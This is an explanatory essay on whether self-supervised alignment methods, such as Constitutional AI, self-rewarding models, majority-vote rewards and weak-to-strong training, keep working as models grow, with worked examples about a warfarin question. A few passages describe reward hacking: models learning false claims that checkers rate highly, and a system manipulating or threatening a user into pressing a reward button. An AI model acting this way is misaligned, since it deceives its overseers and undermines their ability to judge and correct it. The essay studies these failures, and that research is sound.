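# What it would mean for a self-supervised alignment method to keep working as models get stronger

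## How a model can supply its own training signal

Alignment here means getting an AI model to behave as its developers and users intend. Developers usually have people judge the model's outputs, then train the model on those judgments. This works only while the judges are right, and they stop being reliable once they can no longer check the work. Self-supervised alignment methods try to avoid this problem by taking most of the judgments from the model itself. Whether these methods keep working as models get stronger depends a good deal on what those judgments consist of and how much people still contribute to them.

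In pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, a developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts the next word well. The resulting base model holds a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions. In fine-tuning, developers adjust the parameters further with a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. A label is a judgement attached to an example, such as "correct", "unsafe" or "the first answer is better than the second". In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, each output receives a number called a reward, and the training procedure makes high-reward outputs more likely. Since nobody can score millions of outputs by hand, developers usually collect human comparisons and use them to train a second model, called a reward model,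 to predict how people would judge an output. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

People cannot provide reliable labels for work they cannot judge. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No reviewer could reliably tell whether the code does what the user asked, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly. Labels become scarce and unreliable well before models reach that level. According to *Metric Match* (2026), an oncologist's labelling can cost up to $500 an hour, on tasks that can take several hours and still leave room for disagreement. Breaking a hard question into easier ones has limits, because experts may also disagree on a sub-question, such as how relevant one experiment is to whether a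 model is scheming (*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, 2026).

Training on bad labels can also teach models to imitate human mistakes, or to write false claims that people rate highly (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, 2026). The second seems more worrying, because it selects for the errors that checkers miss. One response is to keep the weaker judge and help it, for instance by having models argue opposite sides in front of it, as in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). The other is to rely less on the judge and have the model supply more of the training signal itself.

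### Eliciting and teaching

A self-supervised alignment method trains a model towards intended behaviour using labels or rewards that come mainly from the model itself rather than from people. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) uses the related term "self-improvement" for any training loop that runs without continuous human involvement, including loops with separate teacher models and verifiers. The definition here is narrower about the source of the signal, since a separate teacher or verifier cannot supply most of it.

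The usual explanation for why a model can learn from its own verdicts is that the training elicits knowledge or skill the model already has, rather than teaching it something it lacked. A base model that has read a large amount of medical text may well represent the difference between sound and unsound advice and still produce both, because both occur in the text it learned to continue. Burns and colleagues make the same argument about code. A model that can write a complicated program should, intuitively, also know whether the program follows the user's instructions. This is a hope about how models represent things, and much of the later evidence concerns how often it comes true.

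Self-questioning can't draw out information the model never learned, such as a hospital's private dosing protocol that never appeared in the pretraining text. Even on reasoning tasks, the gains seem to come more from drawing out existing abilities than from learning new ones. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that unsupervised self-training mainly made models more confident in solution paths they already had. These models still did worse than models trained with true answers, especially on open-ended problems.

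Four families of method differ in where they find the signal, and one small task will do to compare them. A patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore knee. Answer A: avoid it, because the two together raise the risk of serious bleeding, and ask a pharmacist about paracetamol. Answer B: ibuprofen is fine if you take it with food. The model must decide which answer is better, and no doctor is going to label the pair. (A is better, but the developers in the example do not know that.)

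### Consistency

One possible training signal is how well the model's verdicts fit together, so developers gather many unlabelled pairs like the warfarin one and look for the set of verdicts that fits best. Part of the fit is logical. "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true, so the verdict should stay the same when the order of the answers changes. Logic alone doesn't determine which answer is better, since preferring B in both orders is just as consistent as preferring A. The rest of the fit depends on what the model knows. If the model has marked down careless advice about other drug interactions, it would predict from those verdicts that A is better in this pair.

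*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization, which searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. An older method, Contrast-Consistent Search, applies a similar idea to the model's internal activations. It looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite values.

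People still choose the pairs and write both the logical rule and the sentence that defines the comparison (perhaps "answer A is safer and more accurate than answer B"). Wen and colleagues add that people would need to check whether the model interprets its instructions as intended. Similarly, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes the search for coherent labels as unsupervised, but the full training pipeline around it as semi-supervised.

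### Critique against written principles

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic wanted to train an assistant that would decline harmful requests and explain why. They replaced all human labels for harm with a short list of rules.

Bai and colleagues used a two-stage procedure. In the first stage, they took an assistant that RLHF had trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. They then asked it to criticise its reply according to a written principle and to rewrite the reply accordingly. They did this four times per prompt, each time drawing a principle at random from a list of 16, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten replies. In the second stage, this fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each prompt, and a separate feedback model, typically a pretrained one, answered a multiple-choice question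 about which reply better satisfied a principle. They used the probabilities that the feedback model gave to options (A) and (B) as the label, so a 60–40 split counted for less than a 95–5 split. The rest was ordinary RLHF. They fitted a preference model (a reward model built from comparisons) to the labels and used it as the reward for training the assistant.

The warfarin pair fits this format. A developer writes a principle, such as "choose the answer that a careful pharmacist would rather see a patient follow", and the feedback model assigns A a probability of 85%. In the first stage, a model given answer B would ideally notice that the answer lacks a warning about bleeding and rewrite it to resemble A.

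People contributed more than the method's name suggests. They wrote the 16 principles, which Bai and colleagues admit they chose in a fairly ad hoc way, and the worked examples that showed the model how to critique and label responses. They wrote 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful responses, and a model generated another 140,335. People also made all 135,296 comparisons used as helpfulness labels.

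On harmlessness, crowdworkers preferred the new assistants to ones trained on human labels for harm, although overtrained assistants became preachy and told users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues also tested language models as judges on 438 comparisons and found that more capable models picked the better reply more often. But they wrote that AI supervision can keep up only if the supervisor's capability grows in proportion to that of the model it supervises, and only if the supervisor itself stays aligned. Better scores as a judge are evidence of capability, but they don't show whether the supervisor stays aligned.

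Anthropic has since replaced the list of principles with a long explanatory document. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models, and credits several of them as contributors. Claude models use the text to generate training material, including rankings of possible responses. Anthropic concedes in its announcement that even if its current methods succeed, "we might fail later as models become more capable".

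### A model that scores its own answers

In Constitutional AI, the judge stays fixed while the assistant learns. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) combined the two, so the model being trained also scores the responses. They did this because a frozen reward model fitted to human preferences might limit the assistant to roughly human level.

Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. In each round, a separate, fixed model wrote new prompts, and the model in training wrote four answers to each. It then scored each answer three times, out of five, against a written rubric, and the researchers averaged the scores. They paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one, discarding ties. They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the higher-scoring answer more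 likely relative to the other without a separate reward model. The improved model scored the answers in the next round.

For the warfarin question, A and B might be two of the four answers. If A averages 4.3 and B 2.7, the pair "A over B" goes into the training set. The rubric is somewhat concerning because it awards points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, but not directly for truth. Answer B is relevant, clear and easy to act on, so a model that misses the interaction could score it too highly.

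People supplied the rubric, 3,200 human-written examples of good answers, and the rankings behind 1,630 examples of good marking. The marking examples were written by a model, and Yuan and colleagues kept only those whose scores put the answers in the same order as human rankers had. When GPT-4 judged the results, the model from the third iteration won 47.7% of its comparisons with the second and lost 12.5%. Its marking also agreed more closely with human rankings. The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, which Yuan and colleagues read as a sign that the training mostly helped it make better use of knowledge it already had.

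*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a later theoretical paper, simplifies the idea by removing the rubric. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it, so the model is rewarded for confidence.

### Majority vote and confidence

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, sort rewards of this sort into two groups. Certainty-based rewards measure how sure the model was while it wrote. A simple version averages the log-probability of each word (strictly, each token, a word or piece of one) given the question *x* and the words before it:

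r(x, y) = (1/|y|) · Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

where *y* is the output, |y| its length and π the model's probability. Ensemble-based rewards measure agreement among several attempts at the same question. The best-known example comes from Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*. They sampled 64 responses to a question, used a small program to extract the final answer from each, and took the most common answer as the label. A response earned 1 if it matched the label and 0 if it did not, and reinforcement learning did the rest, with large gains on mathematics tests.

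Suppose a developer has the model compare the two warfarin answers 64 times, reasoning afresh each time, and it favours A in 45 of them. Those 45 attempts get a reward of 1 and the other 19 get 0, which makes reasoning that leads to A more likely. A confidence reward would instead be highest for the reasoning the model wrote most confidently, regardless of its verdict or how many other attempts agreed.

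Voting works here only because the task has two possible verdicts. If the model wrote free-form advice instead, someone would need a rule for when two pieces of advice count as the same, and He and colleagues note that many general tasks have no suitable rule. People supply that rule, the program that extracts the answers, and the questions. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, went further than most by having the model write its own questions from a single prompt naming a topic, such as algebra word problems. The model earned a reward for a question when some, but not all, of the attempted solutions agreed, a rough sign of suitable difficulty. The researchers still chose the topics and the reward rules, and they decided that a majority vote was enough for arithmetic but that programs had to be run against tests.

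But if the model leans towards B, the vote will reward B, and more samples will only make that outcome more certain. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a wrong majority generally cannot be identified without outside supervision. The other three families have much the same problem. A model that has learned from a lot of casual advice about taking ibuprofen with food could produce a coherent set of labels, a fluent critique and a high mark that all favour the wrong answer.

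### The weak-to-strong set-up

To find out how often this happens, researchers need tasks on which somebody knows the right answers and keeps them out of the training. Burns and colleagues provided a simple design. They fine-tune a small model on correct labels and have it label a fresh set of examples, some of them wrongly. They then train a much larger model on those flawed labels; the small model is the weak supervisor and the large one the strong student. Finally they train another copy of the large model on correct labels, and its performance is the strong ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance that the student covers:

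PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor judges 60% of medical pairs correctly, the ceiling is 80%, and the strong student reaches 72%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.6. In the analogy from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the weak model plays the part of human overseers, and the strong model plays the part of future AI systems far more intelligent than the people who may have to oversee them.

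Plain weak-to-strong training is not self-supervised, because the student's labels come from another model. It is still relevant because researchers can vary the capability gap between supervisor and student while holding back the correct answers for scoring. Burns and colleagues, for example, used models spanning seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. Researchers can also test self-supervised methods this way. Wen and colleagues describe unsupervised elicitation as the special case that ignores the weak supervisor. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues compared it with training on weak labels, scoring both against the same held-out answers.

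## Three kinds of growth, and what "keeps working" could mean

Anyone who says that an alignment method scales has to say what is growing and what would count as still working. In his Arbital essay *Scalable AI control*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a technique can scale only with a particular kind of progress, because AI doesn't advance along a single dimension. His later essay *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* lists several things that grow separately, including data, computing power, the richness of the models and the quality of the training algorithms.

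Three kinds of growth matter most for self-supervised methods. Data volume is the number of distinct examples that the method labels or rewards during training. Model size is the scale of the pretrained model, measured in parameters or pretraining compute. The capability gap is how much more capable the model is than the person or system that supervises or checks it.

### Changing one at a time

Suppose a developer uses an 8-billion-parameter model to label drug questions like the warfarin pair. If the developer collects 100,000 pairs instead of 1,000, only the amount of data has changed. The model is the same size, and the pharmacists who spot-check its answers know no more than before.

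In the weak-to-strong set-up, "more data" can mean two things. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical study of one model learning from another, distinguishes between the N examples the teacher learns from and the n further examples the teacher then labels for the student. Increasing n gives the student more labels from the same teacher, including its mistakes. A larger N should improve the teacher and so narrow the gap between teacher and student, which means that only an increase in n changes the amount of data without also changing the teacher.

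Model size can grow while the gap stays the same, provided the supervisor grows too. To say this exactly, one needs a unit for the gap. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, use the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings gives the chance that the overseer beats the model it oversees:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_overseen − E_overseer) / 400))

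A supervisor rated 1,000 and a student rated 1,200 are 200 points apart, and so are a supervisor rated 1,300 and a student rated 1,500. In both pairs, the supervisor would win about 24% of contests. An experiment that moved from the weaker pair to the stronger one would test growth at a fixed gap, but human supervisors face a growing gap, because the student improves while they stay at the same level.

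The size of the gap also depends on the task. Engels and colleagues model skill at a task as rising with general ability only between two thresholds. Below the lower threshold a player is very bad at the task, and above the upper one it can't get any better. For example, two superintelligent players of noughts and crosses would always draw, even if their general abilities were far apart.

The gap can change while the student stays the same size. In one experiment, *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) paired one student, Qwen-7B, with 28 smaller language models as supervisors, one at a time. A developer can also widen the gap without adding parameters, by training the same model further or giving it longer to reason.

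Results about one kind of growth are a poor guide to the others because each kind changes something different. More data means more verdicts from the same judge, while a larger model may know things that the smaller one did not. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student that only fitted its weak supervisor's labels should copy them perfectly, however much the student knew. Many experiments also change two things at once. When Burns and colleagues kept the supervisor fixed and enlarged the student, they increased both model size and the gap between student and supervisor. The larger students recovered a greater share of the distance to the ceiling on language tasks but a smaller share on chess puzzles.

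### Two readings of the gap

In weak-to-strong training, the capability gap lies between the labeller and the student, and researchers set it by choosing the two models. When a model labels for itself, as in the method of Wen and colleagues, that gap vanishes, since the same pretrained model produces the labels and learns from them. (Constitutional AI falls in between, because a gap can open if the developers upgrade the assistant and leave its separate judge alone.)

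People still choose the questions, inspect samples of the output and decide whether the result is fit to use, so the gap that matters is between the model and these people.

Wen and colleagues tested a task where this gap was already wide. They showed a model two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be the man's. Five human annotators got 60% of the test pairs right, and the model trained on its own labels got 80%. The annotators' labels were perfectly consistent, so consistency did not reveal how often they were wrong.

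The researchers could score everyone because the bloggers had stated their own gender. Without that record, a person checking the model's answers could make the results worse by overruling it whenever they disagreed. If the person's errors and the model's errors were independent, the two would disagree on 44% of pairs, and the model would be right in nearly three quarters of those disagreements.

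Experiments can also depend on correct answers in less obvious ways. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, although they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks. Contrast-Consistent Search finds a direction in a model's activations but does not determine which end is "true", so Canavan and colleagues used correct labels to pick the end that scored better. That choice takes only one bit of information, but if the model were far more capable than its checkers, they would have to get that bit another way.

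### Five candidate definitions

Suppose a developer applies the same method at successive stages of growth and measures the result each time. "It keeps working" could mean at least five things.

**Accuracy does not fall.** The model at each stage scores at least as well on a fixed test as the one before. This is easy to measure and fairly easy to satisfy, since a larger model may improve for reasons that have little to do with the alignment method. A fixed test also goes out of date, because people give stronger models harder work.

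**Accuracy stays close to the strong ceiling.** The ceiling is the accuracy of the same model trained on correct labels, which Burns and colleagues treat as a measure of the model's full knowledge of the task. The usual measure is performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling that the student closes.

Suppose the supervisor always scores 60. A student that scores 75 under a ceiling of 80 has a PGR of 15/20, or 0.75. A larger student scores 80, but its ceiling is 95, so its PGR is 20/35, or about 0.57. Accuracy rose by 5 points while the shortfall from the ceiling grew from 5 points to 15, so the method improved by the first measure and got worse by the second. The larger student would have needed to score 86.25 to keep the PGR at 0.75.

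Which number matters depends on what the developer cares about. A developer who wants a useful product can be pleased with 80, but one who worries about abilities that training has failed to direct should look at the missing 15 points.

PGR has some awkward properties. Any score above zero means the student beat its supervisor, which Wu and colleagues treat as a separate, lower standard of success. The ratio becomes unstable when the supervisor is already near the ceiling. With a supervisor at 79 and a ceiling of 80, one point of noise in the student's score changes the PGR by 1.0. A model that labels its own data has no weak supervisor, so somebody has to choose a stand-in for the formula. If people fill that role in the blog task, the PGR is (80 − 60) / (80 − 60), a perfect 1. A model with a perfect PGR still gets 35% of its answers wrong if the ceiling is 65.

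**The method still beats human labels.** The comparison is now with the same model trained on whatever labels people can actually provide. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) gives a version of this for weak-to-strong training, called the outperforming ratio:

OPR = error of the strong model trained on the few clean labels available / error of the student trained on weak labels

Both errors are measured above the lowest attainable error. If the model trained on clean labels has an error of 24 and the student has an error of 20, the ratio is 1.2 and weak supervision was worthwhile. If the ratio is below 1, the developer would do better to train only on the clean labels, which would also save computation.

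This is probably the most practical of the five definitions for someone choosing a method this year. Over a longer period it can mislead, because human labels get worse as tasks become too hard for people. For example, a method might score 80 where training on human labels scores 75, then score 70 against 60 on harder questions. Its lead would have doubled even though its accuracy had dropped by ten points.

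"Human labels" can also mean different things in the same experiment. One of the tasks Wen and colleagues used was judging which of two replies is more helpful and harmless. Each human training label came from a single annotator, while the correct answers in the test were the majority view of four. Beating human labels on this task meant matching that majority more often than a model trained on single annotators' labels did. That is an improvement, but it isn't evidence that the model judges better than people do.

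**Failures stay below a fixed rate.** Other dangerous technologies have such standards. Engels and colleagues cite US requirements of fewer than 10⁻⁵ fatalities per flight hour for aircraft and a core-damage frequency below 10⁻⁴ per year for nuclear reactors. A fixed limit is attractive because it doesn't change when the model improves or the human labels get worse.

It is hard to show that a method meets this standard. To be 95% confident that failures are rarer than 1 in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 independent answers in a row without a failure, and someone must check every one correctly. Developers use self-supervised methods because correct checks are scarce. It also matters whether failures are counted per answer or in total, because at a constant rate per answer, a model that answers a hundred times as many questions fails a hundred times as often.

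**Failures remain detectable.** The checkers recognise at least a stated share of the failures and flag no more than a stated share of the good answers. The limit on false alarms is necessary because a checker who flags everything catches every failure. Whether a method meets this definition depends on the gap between the model and the people checking it. The model's own confidence can't reliably replace their checks. When Canavan and colleagues mixed arithmetic problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, no technique they tried reliably gave high confidence on the arithmetic and low confidence on the opinions.

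### Averages and worst cases

Accuracy, PGR and the comparison with human labels are all averages. Christiano's essay *Low stakes alignment* argues that an average is good enough when a situation is low-stakes, meaning that people care very little about any small number of decisions. In such a situation, the system may behave badly for a while when conditions change, but its developers keep collecting data and retraining it, and it adapts before anything irreversible happens.

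The formal version compares the system with an aligned one over T decisions. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, and k the number of decisions that pass before the developers can retrain on what happened. The goal is for the total shortfall to be at most of the order of

ρ · k · √T

The total shortfall grows with the square root of T, so the average per decision shrinks as T grows. Over a million decisions, √T is 1,000, so the average is on the order of ρk/1,000. But if a single decision can do enormous damage, ρ is so large that the bound gives no useful guarantee. Christiano also notes that the proof covers only convex training problems, which are a simple class. He expects neural networks to behave similarly but does not prove it.

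The argument assumes a perfect objective, meaning that the feedback correctly identifies a bad decision once the system has made it. This assumption may not hold for a self-supervised method. If the model supplies the feedback and approves of its own bad decision, retraining will reinforce the decision. Low stakes don't fully protect against failure either. Christiano describes a world where every big change has to happen in tiny pieces, but things still get worse because people can't understand the pieces.

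When stakes are high, the worst case matters. *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* points out that a model with excellent average performance can behave arbitrarily badly on a small part of its training distribution. A change in the world that breaks one deployed system may also break many others at once. Christiano hopes that a system given a bad input will at least never actively try to hurt people, even if it performs imperfectly.

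Tests tend to miss rare failures because they are small. Evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, according to Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They start from each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a sampled output shows the unwanted behaviour, and define three measures of risk. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the queries. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose probability exceeds some threshold. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each query gets one answer:

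1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The measures give different results for two methods with the same average error rate. One has scattered errors, so every query has a 0.1% chance of a wrong answer. The other has concentrated errors, always failing on one kind of question that makes up 0.1% of queries and never failing elsewhere.

| Measure | Scattered errors | Concentrated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
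| Aggregate risk over 1,000 random queries | 63% | 63% |
| Share of queries that fail more than half the time | 0% | 0.1% |
| Worst-query risk, over a very large sample | 0.1% | 100% |

Jones and colleagues also forecast rare failures from small tests. They took the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a test, fit a line relating them, after a logarithmic transformation, to the number of queries, and extended the line to the scale of deployment. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

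The forecasts need test queries that resemble the real ones and an automatic way to recognise the behaviour. A keyword in the answer served as a rough sign of dangerous chemistry, but no keyword marks a subtly wrong medical judgment. Concentrated errors would also be hard to forecast, since 900 random queries have a 41% chance of containing none of the affected questions, and a line fitted to the other questions would probably not reveal them.

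### Christiano's standard and the list in Burns and colleagues

Christiano's definition of scalability is demanding. *Scalable AI control* defines scalable techniques as ones that continue to work, and preferably work better, as AI systems become more capable. *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* says a scalable technique "continues to work just as well" when the underlying learning system becomes much more powerful. A technique can still qualify if it requires a little extra effort, such as making each new system 1% harder to deploy, but not if it depends on future researchers discovering something unknown.

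"Work" here is closer in meaning to the ceiling than to accuracy. Christiano wants to minimise the gap between how well AI systems can serve people's values and how well they can serve other values. One of the essay's examples is a car that learns to drive by copying a human expert. The expert takes a few hundred milliseconds to react to brake lights, so the car does too. Better learning algorithms would never make this car drive worse, so it would pass a test that checked only whether accuracy falls. It still isn't scalable, because it would keep the expert's delay even when better systems could brake sooner.

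In the other example, a user presses a reward button when a learning system does a good job. Once the system is better than the user at planning parties, it learns to produce plans that look good to the user, whether or not the party would be good. A more capable system might also find it easier to manipulate or threaten the user into pressing the button. The recorded rewards could keep rising throughout.

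Burns and colleagues had no complete answer to what would convince them that the problem of aligning superhuman models had a solution, but they expected to need substantial progress in three areas. The first is experiments that resemble the real problem more closely. They suggest checking the current experiments by having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest models. The second is methods that scale. They list properties that researchers might measure without correct labels: the trained model should disagree with its supervisor when the supervisor is wrong, the concept it learns should be natural or salient to it, and its answers should be consistent. The third is a scientific understanding of when and why the methods work, because enough trust will not come "from strong benchmark performance alone".

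Christiano's definition describes the method itself, whereas the list in Burns and colleagues is mostly about the evidence that a method will scale. A method could be scalable in Christiano's sense without anyone being able to know it. This is why Burns and colleagues ask whether researchers can estimate a model's errors without labels, extrapolate them across many orders of magnitude, and trust the method once another training process starts optimising against it. Christiano prefers an argument that holds even when conditions are adverse to the method. On either view, improvement so far is not enough to declare success.

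### A method that is right 99.9% of the time

Suppose a self-supervised method has trained a model to answer questions about drugs, and the model's accuracy rose from 99.5% to 99.9% in the latest stage of growth. The model still makes 1,000 mistakes in a million answers, and each mistake is telling a patient that a dangerous combination of drugs is safe.

Accuracy did not fall, so the method passes that test. If the weak supervisor scores 95% and the ceiling is 99.95%, the PGR is 4.9/4.95, or about 0.99, close to perfect. If training on human labels would have given 98%, the method beats that with a twentieth of the errors.

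In that last comparison, the 1,000 errors could still have a larger combined effect than the 20,000 if they all fall in the same direction. Suppose the 20,000 errors from human labels fall randomly in both directions, some too reassuring and some too cautious. They don't cancel for an individual patient, but they partly cancel in a total, such as how much of a drug a health system prescribes. If each error moves that total by one unit, 20,000 random errors would typically shift it by about 141 units (the square root of 20,000), while 1,000 errors in the same direction would shift it by 1,000.

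Under a fixed failure rate, whether the method passes depends on the limit. It passes at 1 in 100 and fails badly at the aircraft standard of 1 in 100,000, regardless of the direction of the errors. On the criteria listed by Burns and colleagues, the method could do well on consistency, since a model that steadily leans towards reassurance may never contradict itself. It would fail on understanding, because nobody could explain where the leaning came from or why it should stay rare.

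Christiano's standard is harder to apply. If the method had been 99.9% accurate at every stage, one could say that it kept working equally well. But errors that all favour reassurance are a small instance of the gap Christiano wants to close between serving the patient and serving something else. The same error rate would also do more harm as people relied on the model for more important decisions.

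How likely such a case is remains unclear. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models the same question at least 30 times and split their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that recurs in every attempt, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. Their measure of incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 when a model always makes the same mistake and 1 when its mistakes follow no pattern. The mix of bias and variance can change even as total error falls. In tests on the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors on the hardest questions tended to be more random, although the trend was noisy. This is some reason to doubt that stronger models will mostly fail in one consistent direction.

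On easy questions, however, the remaining errors became more consistent as the models grew. A task on which a model is 99.9% accurate is presumably easy for it, so the same may be true of the drug example. The measure also covers only part of the worry, because Hägele and colleagues look at whether a model repeats its mistake on one question. A model could do that on a thousand questions while erring in a different direction on each.

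Whether an audit catches the failures depends on what the reviewer knows. A random audit of 1,000 answers has a 63% chance of including at least one of the mistakes. A pharmacist who knows the interaction would recognise the mistake, and because the errors share a pattern, that one discovery could lead to all the others. A reviewer who also believes the combination is safe would approve every answer, and a larger audit wouldn't help.

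## More data from an imperfect supervisor

The number of labels is the easiest thing to scale up, because a model can label another million examples overnight. If nothing else changes, whether the extra labels help depends mostly on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes.

### Random and systematic errors

Take a supervisor that gets 30% of drug comparisons wrong, with each mistake independent of the others, as if it were tossing a weighted coin. Suppose 21 of the comparisons turn on the same fact about blood thinners, and the student learns whichever answer most of the labels support. It learns the wrong answer only if at least 11 of the 21 labels are wrong:

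P(majority wrong) = Σₖ₌₁₁²¹ C(21, k) · 0.3ᵏ · 0.7²¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.026

So the student gets this fact right about 97% of the time, using labels that are right only 70% of the time. With 5 labels the figure would be 84%, and with 101 it would be above 99.99%.

A second supervisor is right on 90% of comparisons. The other 10% are questions that combine a blood thinner with an anti-inflammatory painkiller, and on these it always prefers the reassuring answer, which is wrong. A majority vote over 21 of its labels would therefore still be wrong on these questions, as would a vote over 21 million. A student that learns to reproduce this supervisor's labels ends up 90% accurate, while the student of the less accurate supervisor approaches 100%.

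Most real errors are probably a mixture. If the errors on any two labels have correlation ρ, then averaging n labels reduces the noise only as much as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.2, 21 labels are worth about 4 independent ones, and an unlimited number are worth only 5.

### The imitation limit

Unless a developer adds randomness to its output, a weak model gives the same answer to the same question every time, so its mistakes are a fixed function of the question. They look random to a student that has seen too few examples to learn that function. With enough examples, a capable student can learn the weak model's mistakes along with its correct answers.

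Write f_T(x) for the supervisor's answer to question x. A student that simply fits the supervisor's labels looks for the function f that minimises the average disagreement:

E[(f(x) − f_T(x))²]

The lowest possible value is zero, and the student reaches it by copying the supervisor exactly. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so nothing in it moves the student towards that answer. The student then has the same accuracy as the supervisor, so its PGR is 0. Burns and colleagues pointed out this limit, which requires unlimited examples, a student able to represent everything the supervisor does, and training that continues until the fit is exact.

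*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) examines how student language models perform as they get more data from a teacher model. In distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next word. The teacher is usually the larger model, but the experiments also included students larger than their teachers. The models had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, and the students trained on 8 billion to 512 billion tokens of teacher-labelled text. Students larger than their teachers at first predicted real text better than the teachers did, but with enough further data their error rose and eventually matched the teacher's.

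Busbridge and colleagues explain the end of this curve much as above: the larger student can represent the teacher's function, and it has trained on enough of the teacher's outputs to determine that function. They point out that this doesn't explain why the student does better than the teacher in the middle of the curve. Their fitted scaling law doesn't explain it either, because it adds a positive quantity to the teacher's error and so never predicts a student that beats its teacher. The evidence for such students comes from the measured curves.

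They also compared distillation with training the same student on the real text. Distillation could produce a better student with a modest number of tokens, but real text always produced a better one with enough tokens. A developer with plenty of correct labels should therefore not expect a supervisor's labels to stay competitive as the amount of training data grows.

These amounts are hard to translate into alignment labels. A teacher's probabilities for every possible next word reveal far more about the teacher than a verdict of "A is better" does, so the students probably approached the limit after fewer examples than they would have with simple verdicts. But alignment datasets are tiny by comparison, often thousands of labels, and Burns and colleagues still saw overfitting to weak labels in models from the GPT-4 family.

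### Why the student does better on limited data

Hägele and colleagues split error into bias² and variance by repeating the question. The same split applies here, but the supervisor's whole training run is repeated instead, each time on a fresh sample. Bias is then the distance between the average supervisor and the truth, and variance is how much individual supervisors scatter around that average.

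A student can remove some of the variance if it learns the supervisor's broad patterns before its quirks. Suppose the task has a strong component, which matters in almost every question, and a faint one. The strong component's true value is 10, and the supervisor's estimate is typically off by 1. The faint component's true value is 0, and the supervisor's estimate is typically off by 2. The supervisor's total squared error is 1² + 2² = 5.

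With limited data, the student might absorb 95% of the supervisor's strong component and 30% of its faint one. Its squared error is then

- strong component, bias²: (0.05 × 10)² = 0.25
- strong component, variance: (0.95 × 1)² ≈ 0.90
- faint component, variance: (0.30 × 2)² = 0.36

for a total of about 1.5, less than a third of the supervisor's. As the labels accumulate, both fractions approach 100% and the error climbs back to 5.

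The gain depends on the true values. If the faint component's true value were 3 instead of 0, the student would lose 70% of it. This would add 2.1² = 4.41 to the student's error, for a total of about 5.9, making it worse than its supervisor. The student doesn't usually correct bias in the strong component either. If supervisors on average put that value at 8 instead of 10, a student that learns 95% of it ends up at 7.6, slightly further from the true value.

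### When the student's error falls faster

Several theoretical papers from 2026 work this out exactly for simple models. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a network with one hidden layer of fixed random features, so training adjusts only the output weights. Ridge regression penalizes large weights, which discourages the model from fitting every quirk in its data. The teacher learns from n noisy but otherwise correct labels, and the student learns only from the teacher's answers to new questions.

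The theorems assume that both the strength of the features and the size of the truth's components fall off as power laws. The strength of the k-th feature direction is k^(−α), with α > 1, and a second number, r, sets how quickly the truth's components shrink. Suppose the teacher's penalty lets it fit about n^z separate directions in the data, with z between 0 and 1. If it has plenty of features, its error has two parts:

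variance ∝ n^z / n = n^(−(1 − z))

bias² ∝ n^(−2αRz), where R is the smaller of r and 1

Fitting more directions lowers the bias and raises the variance. Their total falls fastest at z = 1/(1 + 2αR), where both shrink at the same rate.

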